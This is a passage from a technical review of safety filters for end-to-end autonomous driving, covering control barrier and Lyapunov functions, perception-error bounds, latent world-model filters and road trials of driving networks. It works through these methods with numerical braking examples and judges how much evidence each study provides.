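Earlier alarms would help, and so would driving more slowly before any alarm. At 5 m/s on the same ice, the car needs only 9 metres to stop, so a warning of 1.8 seconds would be enough. Choosing that speed in advance requires an estimate of friction. A safety filter that corrects individual commands instead of switching controllers also requires one.

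## Safety filters and what their proofs assume

A safety filter checks every command against a model of the car, so it can correct a wrong command even when the network's uncertainty is low. The handover methods of Lee and colleagues act only when that uncertainty rises. Many filters come with a proof that the car will never leave a set of safe states. The proof holds only if the car responds as the model predicts and the filter has accurate enough information about the scene.

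### How a barrier function limits a command

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at a distance D, and its engineers assume that full braking slows it at a rate b. Let

h = D − v²/(2b).

The value h is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle if the car braked fully now, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 40 metres away and a full-braking deceleration b of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so h is 15 metres. The safe set contains all states where h is at least zero.

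A function like h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number chosen by the engineers. While h is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition therefore stays there.

In the example, D shrinks at the rate v and the command is an acceleration u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. The condition then becomes

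u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. The filter outputs the command that minimises (u − u₀)² while satisfying the condition, where u₀ is the network's own command. It therefore leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged, but replaces a command to hold the car's speed with braking at 2 m/s². With steering and several obstacles, the problem becomes a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve at every control step.

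No gain in comfort or progress can outweigh such a limit. Many other controllers treat obstacles as costs instead. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) pass the output of a camera-and-lidar network to a model predictive controller whose cost rises near obstacles, with a larger weight for cyclists and pedestrians than for vehicles. The controller balances this cost against following the planned path and driving smoothly, so it could pass close to an obstacle if doing so kept the vehicle nearer the path or made the drive smoother.

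### A barrier layer inside the network

A filter added after training can conflict with the network, because the network was trained without it. *BarrierNet* (2021) makes the quadratic program the last layer of a network, so that training errors pass back through it to the earlier layers. The first tests involved merging traffic and robots moving around obstacles. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then used the layer in a network that drives from one front camera.

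Their network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading error and the position of the obstacle. It also proposes an acceleration and a steering rate, which the last layer corrects. The barrier function for an obstacle is

h = s² + (y − y₀)² − r²,

where s is the distance to the obstacle along the road, y and y₀ are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and r is the radius of a disc that covers the obstacle. Acceleration and steering rate affect dh/dt only after a moment, through the speed and the steering angle. The condition therefore has two stages. In its simplest form, the layer defines ψ = dh/dt + p₁h and requires

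dψ/dt + p₂ψ ≥ 0.

The positive numbers p₁ and p₂ play the role of α. With fixed values, a car tends to stay further from obstacles than necessary, so the network sets p₁ and p₂ from the image. It learns to do this from an expert, a model predictive controller with access to the true state.

Xiao and colleagues trained the network on about 400,000 images from the VISTA simulator and tested it there on single obstacles:

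| Network | Crash rate (%) | Smallest clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 53 | 0.43 |
| With the barrier layer | 28 | 0.55 |
| With the barrier layer and the true obstacle data | 3 | 0.61 |

The barrier layer lowered the crash rate by 25 percentage points, and replacing the camera's estimates with true values lowered it by another 25, so most of the remaining crashes came from perception. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful, since they can place an obstacle on the wrong side of the car. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the last 3 per cent came from differences between the model and the simulated car, and from the layer enforcing the condition only at discrete time steps.

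Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for example when the barrier condition requires harder braking than the car can produce. Xiao and colleagues omit the limits on acceleration and steering rate during training and restore them when the car is driving. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar image could still leave the program without a solution, and suggest adding another barrier condition to prevent this.

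They also drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered rural test site, mostly past virtual obstacles inserted into the camera image and occasionally past a parked car. They compared the paths with and without the layer but reported no crash rates. With the layer, the car kept more clearance and avoided an obstacle that the uncorrected commands did not avoid. In one run, the tyres slipped in the snow beside the road, and the car returned slowly even with the steering at its limit. The bicycle model in the barrier layer has no tyre forces, so the proof does not cover this situation.

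### Steering back to the lane centre

A barrier function keeps the car inside a set of states, but it doesn't guide the car to any particular state within it. A control Lyapunov function V does this. It is zero at the target, here the lane centre, and positive elsewhere, and the controller has to satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −λV.

V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.5 per second, V is at most 37 per cent of its initial value after two seconds.

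Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, let the camera image shape this function. In their introductory example,

V = d² + cμ²,

where d is the distance from the lane centre, μ is the heading error in radians and c is set by the network. With d = 1 metre and μ = 0.1, heading contributes 1 per cent of V if c = 1, and half of it if c = 100. The car can thus concentrate on getting back to the middle when it is far away, and on lining up with the road once it is close. Wang and colleagues call this shifting emphasis "stability attention". A fixed function has to compromise, because one that works on straight roads may respond too slowly in a sharp bend.

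They compared controllers in VISTA over 100 drives. The table gives the average distance from the lane centre:

| Controller | With the true state (m) | With the camera (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.011 | – |
| Ordinary end-to-end network | – | 0.573 |
| Fixed Lyapunov function | 0.150 | 0.328 |
| Lyapunov function with stability attention | 0.085 | 0.218 |

Stability attention helped with both kinds of input, but perception again accounted for more than half of the remaining error. Model predictive control was the most accurate, though it took 0.8 seconds per command, compared with about 0.03 seconds for the Lyapunov methods.

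In three trials on a real car at different times of day, the new method needed fewer human interventions than the ordinary network. Both failed more often at one sharp bend, where low sun and its reflection from the snow washed out the image. Wang and colleagues also tried solving the program for many possible states and choosing the most likely command. In the trials most affected by the sun, this reduced the average deviation from 1.29 to 0.84 metres.

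Their stability proof requires the correct state. Because V depends on the image, the full condition also contains a term for how fast the image changes. Wang and colleagues set that term to zero in their driving system and left estimating it to future work. Sudden glare changes the image quickly, so the omission matters most in the conditions that caused most of the interventions.

### Allowing for errors in the camera's estimates

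Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build perception error into the barrier condition. The filter has only an estimate x̂ of the true state x, and the distance between the two is at most ε. The rate of change of h has a part F(x) that does not depend on the command and a part G(x)u that does. The filter then requires

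F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −αh(x̂).

The Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the most that F, αh and G can change per unit of error in the state. Subtracting the error term makes the condition strict enough to hold for every state the car might really be in.

In the braking example, F = −v and G = −v/b. Suppose the speed is exact but the camera may misjudge the distance by up to 3 metres. F and G don't depend on distance, so L₁ and L₃ are zero, while αh changes by α for every metre of error. The error term is therefore 3α, which has the same effect as reducing the margin from 15 to 12 metres. With α = 1 per second, the filter now brakes at 3.2 m/s² or more. If the speed were uncertain too, the term with |u| would matter, because the effect of braking on h depends on the speed.

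The proof rests on assumptions that are hard to meet on a road:

| The proof assumes that | On a road |
|---|---|
| The equations of motion are correct | Mass, brakes and road surface change |
| The error never exceeds ε in any safe state | One washed-out image may exceed it |
| Each measurement determines the whole state | The same image can occur with or without a child behind a van |
| A suitable command always exists, however large | Brakes and tyres have limits |
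| The Lipschitz constants are large enough | Engineers usually have to estimate them |

The theorem requires each measurement to determine the state, which rules out partial observability. It covers errors in estimating the position of a visible car, but not a pedestrian hidden from the camera.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from the view of a fixed virtual camera. With an assumed ε of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary barrier filter did not. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the proof did not strictly apply to that run.

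For practical use, they suggest letting the program violate the condition slightly, at a large penalty, so that it always has a solution. This relaxed filter no longer guarantees safety.

### When the brakes are weaker than assumed

Now suppose the camera measures the 40 metres perfectly, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 50 metres to stop, so the true margin is −10 metres. The filter still calculates +15 metres, or +12 with the allowance for camera error, and counts the state as safe.

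Even full braking from this moment would leave the car travelling at 8.9 m/s when it reached the obstacle, and the filter brakes more gently than that at first. If the network would keep the car's speed constant, the filter with α = 1 per second starts by braking at 2 m/s² and brakes harder only as its calculated margin shrinks. Its braking command passes 4 m/s² after about half a second, when the car has covered 9 of the 40 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 10 m/s. The 3-metre allowance makes the filter brake harder at first, but the impact speed is still about 9 m/s.

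An allowance for camera error can compensate for weak brakes only if it is large enough. In this example, it would have to be at least 25 metres, the difference between the two stopping distances. At 10 m/s, 6.25 metres would be enough, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Engineers who want to allow for weak brakes should therefore lower b rather than subtract a fixed distance.

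### Guarantees for a network that copies a safe expert

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, remove the safety filter from the car. During training, an expert that must satisfy a strict barrier condition drives, and a network learns to copy the expert's commands from images. They prove how much of the expert's safety carries over to the network.

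The proof relies on the fact that a car can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary. The training examples therefore have to cover the boundary densely, and the network has to be accurate there. Elsewhere the network may drive quite differently from the expert, so the errors that accumulate in behaviour cloning need not make it unsafe.

Let M be the largest difference between the network's command and the expert's at the training examples, L the most that the network's command can change per unit of change in the state, and r the greatest distance from any state near the boundary to a training example. The expert's condition includes a safety margin of strength φ. If φ and the expert's other margins are large enough, the network keeps the car in the region

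h ≥ −(Lr + M)² / (2φα).

The car may therefore leave the original safe set, but only by a limited amount. With Lr + M = 0.4, φ = 2 and α = 1, h can fall to −0.04. If the error doubled, h could fall to −0.16.

Unlike Dean and colleagues' theorem, this one does not require every image to determine the state, but hidden information weakens its guarantee. If two situations produce identical images but one requires full braking at 8 m/s² and the other requires none, any single command is wrong by at least 4 m/s² in one of them, so M is at least 4 however long the network trains. The theorem also treats the image as a function of the state, so a change in lighting has to count as a change of state.

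Dense coverage becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. With ten examples along each dimension, covering the boundary of a three-dimensional safe set takes about 100 examples, while a ten-dimensional set takes about a billion. The state of a junction with three other cars easily has ten dimensions.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simple car on an oval track. The network controlled the car's speed and turning rate directly, with no delay, mass or tyre forces. The car stayed in the safe set from every tested starting point in three-second drives. However, they acknowledge that the safety margins in the expert's condition were probably much smaller than the theorem requires. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can work without the full guarantee, but it does not show that the guarantee is achievable for a car.

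### Filters learned in a world model

All these methods need an equation for h, which someone has to write in terms of positions and speeds. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the safe set from images instead. An encoder compresses the image into a latent state z, a short list of numbers, and a world model predicts how z changes after an action a. A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter learns the value

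Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′)},

where z′ is the next latent state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Q is the worst score that the car will encounter if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. If the scores along the best available path are 3, 1 and −2, Q is −2. The filter accepts the network's action if Q is above a threshold and otherwise switches to the action with the highest Q.

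Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with a numerical solution based on exact states, using a simulated car avoiding a fixed obstacle. The car travels at constant speed and can only steer, so the comparison doesn't involve braking or grip. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch with a barrier condition on the latent state, which adjusts actions more smoothly.

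A latent filter has no separate list of the safety-relevant variables that its sensors cannot observe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies what happens when the camera misses the information that determines safety. In its experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it always succeeded.

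They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, but it acted earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The extra training taught the filter how to respond to overheating, but it still could not measure the temperature. A privileged critic can help a driving network in the same way.

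Another of their experiments comes closer to the van. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent a spill. The camera could see a spill once it happened but could not predict one. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 in more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills to set a conformal threshold aimed at missing no more than about 12 per cent:

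| Share of trials in which the filter allowed pouring (%) | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14 | 18 |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14 | 60 |

Both filters allowed about as many spills as intended. The camera-only filter did so by stopping nearly every pour, whether or not there was any rice. A driving filter with the same guarantee that could not see behind vans would have to slow down at nearly every van.

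An encoder can discard information before it reaches the filter, even when that information is in the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that if an encoder gives a safe and an unsafe state the same latent value, any filter based on that value makes a mistake in one of them. A separate encoder can recover details the first one discarded, but not details missing from the observation.

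In one test, a ball moved through a simulated maze with a block in a random position. The block was clearly visible in the image, but the world model's latent state did not retain it. The safety filter was then given 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, and it made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

The filter nevertheless met its conformal target of missing 2 per cent of hazards, with an overall miss rate of 1.8 per cent. But it missed 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. The target applies to the average over all hazards, most of which involved the walls. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, missed 2.9 per cent of the block hazards and refused 16 per cent of safe actions, compared with 30 per cent for the original filter. For a car, a low overall miss rate could likewise hide a high one for pedestrians or icy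 bends.

Mootz and colleagues labelled an action safe if the ball could brake afterwards without touching anything. If the brakes later weakened, some of those labels would be wrong, and the filter would have the same problem as the car on the wet road.

### Filters that adapt to the vehicle

A filter can estimate the braking limit. *LBA-CBF* (2026) covers robots whose load or ground friction changes. Its method uses recent motion to account for the current dynamics and checks the barrier condition under several candidate models. If the candidate braking limits in the braking example are 8 and 4 m/s², the margins are 15 and −10 metres. A filter that requires safety under both would have slowed the car earlier, to no more than 17.9 m/s at 40 metres from the obstacle.

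Such a filter could allow higher speeds once the evidence ruled out the weaker brakes. But gentle driving provides little evidence of how hard the car can brake, so until the car has braked hard, the filter has to keep allowing for the weaker brakes or risk the crash described above.

A safety filter can also account for the period in which the controller is still adapting. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) uses a reference model of how the vehicle should move and adjusts the controller until the real vehicle follows it. The safety condition allows for the remaining tracking error and for wrong parameters. The proof again requires that limits on the uncertainty be known in advance.

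*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) makes friction and the size of disturbances inputs to a learned safe set, so the set can shrink on a slippery road. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a full-size vehicle near its limit of grip. They point out that the boundary of a learned safe set is an approximation and does not certify safety. An incorrect friction value would add more error.

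### Bounds estimated from data

Even a conditional guarantee is useful to engineers. They can't check every image a driving network might receive, but they can measure the error in a camera's distance estimates and how hard a car brakes. If a filtered car crashes, investigators can find out which assumption failed, as Xiao and colleagues did by supplying the true obstacle data. Engineers can also keep the same filter when they retrain the driving network, as long as the perception errors stay within the limit.

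The proofs can also guide data collection. Dean and colleagues assume that the perception error at a given state is at most

Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, L describes how quickly the error can change between neighbouring states, and σ reflects noise in the training data. Four times as many examples halve the second term. Engineers can work out how small the error has to be at each state and collect more examples where the tolerance is smallest.

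The main objection is that the limits in the proof must hold without exception, while data can only make exceptions unlikely. Dean and colleagues estimated their Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. That slope can be smaller than the true constant but never larger, so any error is on the unsafe side. They also note that machine-learning theory usually deals with average errors rather than the largest possible error.

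More testing helps only slowly. If engineers test 10,000 independent images and find no distance error above 3 metres, they can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 3 images per 10,000. At 30 images a second, that still allows an error about every two minutes. Many of these errors would be harmless, since the next image might correct them, but errors from glare or fog can last for many frames. The calculation also applies only to roads and weather like those in the test.

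Given this limitation, conformal methods guarantee only a low probability of failure, and only for hazards that resemble the recorded ones. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left for future work a guarantee that covers the actions a planner would choose.

Engineers can make a wrong bound less likely by choosing pessimistic values, but a filter that always assumes icy roads would roughly halve the speed it allows on dry asphalt.

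No value of ε covers a pedestrian who is missing from the estimate. A filter can still allow for one, as with the earlier rows of parked vans, by measuring D to the nearest place from which someone could step out. The camera must then recognise every such place, but a parked van is much easier to detect than a person behind it.

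## Trials on real vehicles

A real car has delays and tyre slip that a simulator may omit, so a road trial tests many assumptions at once. But road trials are slow and risky, and most are short. Mallak and Maalouf could run 100 simulated drives per condition and repeat the same routes for every network. On a road, the light changes between runs, and a comparison may depend on a handful of interventions, the moments when a safety driver takes over. If interventions occur independently, a count of n typically varies by about √n, so a network with four interventions is not clearly worse than one with two over the same distance.

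### The same car at another speed

Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, tested whether a steering network trained at one speed can drive at another. Their one-tenth-scale car had a single front camera and drove around a 17-metre track, about 75 centimetres wide. A person set the speed and the network only steered. Slow laps took about 24 seconds (0.7 m/s) and fast laps about 15 seconds (1.1 m/s). The same "teacher" network drove at both speeds to produce the training data. The table gives the number of collisions in ten laps:

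| Network | Driven slowly | Driven fast |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, trained on slow laps | 0 | 10 |
| One frame, trained on fast laps | 16 | 2 |
| Three frames, trained on slow laps | 0 | 20 |
| Three frames, trained on fast laps | 19 | 8 |

The networks trained on fast laps failed at the seemingly easier task of driving slowly. They turned too early and too sharply and hit the inside wall. The networks trained on slow laps turned too late at the higher speed and hit the outside wall. Differences as large as 2 against 16 collisions are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the trial does not establish whether one frame is better than three, because only one network of each kind drove and a difference of 2 against 8 collisions could be due to chance.

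A command takes effect only after the car has travelled a distance equal to its speed times the delay. At high speed, the driver in the recordings allows for this by starting to turn earlier, and also turns more sharply. The same image of a bend therefore requires different commands at different speeds, which Tampuu and colleagues call a task shift. A network that receives one image cannot correct for this shift, because a single image contains almost no information about speed.

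The mistake then changes the camera images that follow. If the turn begins late, they show the outside wall closer than it was in the recordings. A change in the vehicle has a similar effect. In the earlier example, where the steering gain had dropped to 0.8, the car points about 5 degrees too far towards the outside of the bend after 15 metres, so the road ahead appears rotated by that angle. A network trained on shifted and rotated images will steer to correct this, but the reduced gain will weaken the correction too.

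The new speed also made the input to the three-frame networks unlike their training data, since consecutive frames differ more when the car moves faster. A simple measure of the networks' internal activity distinguished the new speed from the training speed, with an average AUC of 0.91 for networks trained on slow laps and 0.83 for those trained on fast laps.

An open-loop test would have missed most of the problem caused by the change in speed. The single-frame network trained on fast laps had an average steering error of 0.024 on fast recordings and 0.027 on slow ones, but its collisions on the track rose from 2 at high speed to 16 at low speed. Engineers often test new networks at low speed for safety, which could make a network that drives well at high speed look bad.

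### Training for the delay

In a second experiment, Tampuu and colleagues slowed the computer without changing the vehicle. A skilled person had driven the training laps in an average of 8.3 seconds each, at about 2 m/s. At that speed, the car travels about 5 centimetres in the 24 milliseconds the network normally takes to compute, and about 20 centimetres if computing takes 99 milliseconds.

Their remedy was to pair each training image with the steering command that the driver gave slightly later. The network thus learns to predict the command that will be right when the computation ends. They raised the speed until each network began to crash regularly, went back slightly and attempted about 25 laps. The table gives the average lap time in seconds, and a dash means that the car could not complete a lap without a collision at any speed:

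| Computing time | No shift | 50 ms later | 100 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| 49 ms | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | – |
| 74 ms | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.5 | – |
| 99 ms | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 124 ms | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

The best shift was usually longer than the computing time, probably because the car processed one image at a time and each command stayed in force until the next was ready. With a computing time of 99 milliseconds, a command was in force from 99 to 198 milliseconds after its image. The average delay was therefore about 149 milliseconds, close to the best shift of 150.

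A shift that was too long gave worse results than no shift. The network trained with a shift of 150 milliseconds drove well on the slow computer but could not complete a lap on the fast one. Engineers who use this method therefore need to know the delay in advance, and switching to a faster computer can make a car that drove well fail. The experimenter chose each top speed by judgement, so small differences in the table mean little, but differences of two or three seconds are convincing. The longer delay also reduced the number of commands per second, and the trial does not separate the two effects.

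### Copying a controller with better sensors

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, used a real AutoRally car, the one-fifth-scale model that Lee and colleagues simulated in their handover experiments. The 22-kilogram car drove around an oval dirt track about 30 metres long and 3 metres wide. The expert was a model predictive controller with accurate GPS and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. The learner controlled steering and throttle using one camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500.

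Pan and colleagues compared training on recordings of the expert with DAgger, in which the learner also drives during training. At 50 commands a second, 3,000 frames are one minute of driving. Each result is an average over three runs of up to one minute:

| Driver | Training frames | Average speed (m/s) | Share of the minute completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 6.05 | 100 |
| Trained on recordings | 3,000 | 4.97 | 100 |
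| Trained on recordings | 6,000 | 6.02 | 51 |
| Trained on recordings | 9,000 | 5.79 | 53 |
| Trained on recordings | 12,000 | 5.95 | 69 |
| Trained with DAgger | 6,000 | 6.02 | 100 |
| Trained with DAgger | 9,000 | 5.89 | 100 |
| Trained with DAgger | 12,000 | 6.07 | 100 |

The network with the fewest recordings finished its runs because it had not learned to drive as fast as the expert. The averages for the other three imply that at least five of their nine runs ended early, whereas all nine DAgger runs lasted the full minute. These results favour DAgger overall, but three runs per network are too few to rank individual networks. The DAgger networks are also successive stages of a single training process.

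There was no measurable imitation gap, even though the expert had much better sensors. The view of the track shows the car's position, and the wheel sensors measure its speed. Without the wheel speeds, networks trained on recordings copied the expert less accurately.

In Pan and colleagues' trial, the light changed from day to day and the dirt surface shifted between runs, so the DAgger networks coped with some variation in grip. The researchers did not deliberately vary visibility or dynamics, and they did not measure how much the grip varied.

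### From simulation to a full-size car

In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) trained a steering network entirely in the VISTA simulator, then let it drive a 2015 Toyota Prius with one camera. VISTA estimates the depth of each pixel in a recorded image and redraws the scene as the camera would see it if moved up to 1.5 metres sideways or turned up to 15 degrees. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every step before it left its lane, and without the human driver's steering commands.

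The test roads were rural, totalled just over 3 kilometres, had no clear lane markings and did not appear in the training data. The car drove at a constant 20 km/h. Amini and colleagues trained each kind of network three times and tested every version on every road. The VISTA networks needed no intervention in more than 10 kilometres. Networks trained only on ordinary CARLA images could not drive the real car. Networks trained in CARLA with randomised colours, weather and sunlight needed an intervention every 220 metres, and those with real images added to the training needed one every 700 metres.

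These distances are long enough to show that VISTA beat both CARLA methods, but they are weaker evidence of how safe the VISTA networks were. A network that needs an intervention every 3.3 kilometres on average has a 5 per cent chance of driving 10 kilometres without one.

The strongest competitor had learned from real images and human steering, with extra views for recovering from errors. To compare recovery, the researchers started the car off-centre or at an angle and tested each starting position at 15 places. They counted a success if the car returned to the lane centre within five seconds. On average, the VISTA networks recovered more than twice as often as this competitor.

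The trial varied the roads and the starting position but not the vehicle. VISTA moves the simulated car along an arc with exactly the curvature that the network outputs, without modelling slip, mass or delay. At 20 km/h, these omissions hardly matter. Even a bend with a radius of 20 metres requires a sideways acceleration of only 1.5 m/s², which tyres could provide on ice.

Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) later extended this approach in *VISTA 2.0* to lidar and to event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel, and again moved the trained networks to a full-size car. Wang and colleagues also applied it to a different controller, training their stability-attention networks in VISTA before the Lexus trials.

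Simulated images can also supplement real ones. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car that steers and sets its speed from one camera. Only a larger network trained on both real driving and simulated images completed all four test routes. A second network had made the simulated images more realistic. When trained on real data alone, the larger network completed fewer routes. Four routes are a small sample, and the car and track stayed the same throughout.

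### Noise, darkness and snow

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, tested on a real car whether a very small recurrent network could keep its lane when they added noise to the camera images. Their network is "liquid", which means that each neuron's response time depends on its input. In the basic form, a neuron's activity x changes at the rate

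dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where τ and A are learned constants and f depends on the input and the current activity. The response time is 1/(1/τ + f). If τ is 1 second, it is 1 second when f is zero and 0.2 seconds when f is 4 per second.

Lechner and colleagues used convolutional layers to reduce each image to 32 features, which 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections turned into a steering command. They compared this design with a convolutional network and two other recurrent networks at noise variances from 0 to 0.3, and found the liquid network more robust than much larger networks. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had the best open-loop results but did not drive properly under disturbances.

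This trial varied image quality but left the vehicle unchanged. Random noise is easier to handle than fog or a parked van, since averaging over neighbouring pixels or successive frames removes much of it. The networks drove only on the private track where their training data was collected. Only one trained version of each was tested, so differences between them could reflect a lucky training run rather than a better design. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) builds on this work with a related type of neuron, but tests lane keeping in the VISTA simulator.

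In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) tested steering networks in a full-size Lexus on narrow gravel rally roads in Estonia. They trained some networks on camera images and others on lidar images, using about 460 kilometres of human driving from spring to autumn. The car drove a new 4.3-kilometre route in both directions at 80 per cent of the human driver's speed.

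Two camera networks, trained in the same way on the same data, each drove about 8.4 kilometres. One needed two interventions and the other needed four, or one every 4.2 and 2.1 kilometres respectively. This twofold difference could easily be due to chance. The lidar networks drove about 4 kilometres per intervention in autumn and only slightly less at night.

On snow, the lidar networks drove only 226 to 425 metres per intervention. This drop of at least ninefold is much too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Snow changed the shapes and reflections in the lidar image and also reduced the tyres' grip, and the trial did not separate these two effects.

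The camera networks immediately steered off the road both at night and on snow, but a software error had swapped the red and blue channels of their images in those sessions. Based on other drives with the same error, the researchers expected correct colours to make little difference, but they did not repeat the night and snow runs. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the camera networks drive in the dark.

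### One camera or three in city traffic

*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a wider view. Researchers at the British company Wayve trained networks on 30 hours of human driving in a European city and let them control both steering and speed on two new routes of about a kilometre. The first network used a front camera, the second added cameras on the left and right, and the third also received the apparent motion between the last two front images. This is a company report, but it gives the distance and number of attempts for each network.

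Each of the three versions made 26 attempts. The number of interventions below follows from the reported distances and rates for driving without a lead car:

| Input | Distance (m) | Interventions | Metres per intervention | Successful stops behind a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 5,113 | 23 | 222 | 69% of 36 |
| Three cameras | 5,811 | 19 | 306 | 65% of 40 |
| Three cameras and motion | 5,313 | 21 | 253 | 81% of 36 |

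The difference between 23 and 19 interventions could be chance. If the rates stayed the same, each network would have to drive about 20 kilometres to make the difference between one camera and three statistically convincing. The improvement in stopping from 65 to 81 per cent is more suggestive, but only about 1.6 times its standard error.

The single-camera network often drove straight past narrow side roads and cut across the near kerb while turning, because the kerb was outside its view. The three-camera networks mostly avoided these mistakes, but their overall success rate in turns was no better.

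Simply adding features from past frames did not work well, and the side cameras led the network to rely on irrelevant details. Hawke and colleagues therefore added random noise to the side-view and motion features in some training examples. The network could still use these features but could not depend on them completely, which reduces the copying that Wen and colleagues described.

Reducing the training data had a much clearer effect. With the most recent half of the data removed, the single-camera network needed about 39 interventions in 2.6 kilometres. The tests took place in spring, three months after data collection ended in winter, so removing the most recent data may also have made the training light less similar to the test light. Networks trained from scratch drove about as well as the standard version in shade but poorly in bright sun. The standard version used image features learned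 from large collections of other pictures, which also helped in Mallak and Maalouf's simulations.

### When the network does not drive

Testing an experimental network with a hidden pedestrian on a real road would be dangerous. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a safer test with a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled board. A rule-based expert drove six runs of the scenario and three control runs. The networks only produced plans from the recorded images, so they all received identical input, but the test was open-loop.

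Such a test can underrate a policy trained in closed loop. In simulated open-loop tests, one network's plans avoided collisions in 53 per cent of cases after closed-loop training and 77 per cent after open-loop training. The paper suggests that the rate was lower after closed-loop training because the simulator carries out only the first waypoint of each plan, so training neglects the rest. Nine runs are also too few to estimate how often a network would hit a real pedestrian.

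Another approach is to check whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as road tests do. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, a company report, the simulated and real rankings of six policy versions matched for dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.98. The comparison also does not show whether the ranking would hold in a different vehicle.

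### One driving model in several vehicles

Wayve has also moved its driving model from a car to a delivery van. According to ForkLog, a news site, both vehicles had the same six cameras, but the van's were mounted higher and at different angles, and the van was larger and heavier. The transfer therefore changed both the camera view and the vehicle dynamics.

Press accounts of this company trial differ on whether the model needed extra training. *Wayve AI crosses vehicle types* (Payne, 2022) reports that it needed no retraining, which would make the trial an example of zero-shot transfer. ForkLog describes 80 hours of learning to drive the van in simulation, which would make the trial evidence that a model can adapt with a moderate amount of extra training. Wayve's co-founder Alex Kendall called the technology "vehicle-agnostic" in the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, a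 much broader claim than one car and one van can support.

Another company report, in Autonomous Vehicle International, gives an eightfold improvement on a new type of vehicle after training on 100 hours of its data. This implies that the model drove the vehicle much worse before the extra training. The ratio alone does not show how good the final driving was, since an eightfold improvement could mean going from one intervention per kilometre to one every 8 kilometres, or from one every 100 kilometres to one every 800.

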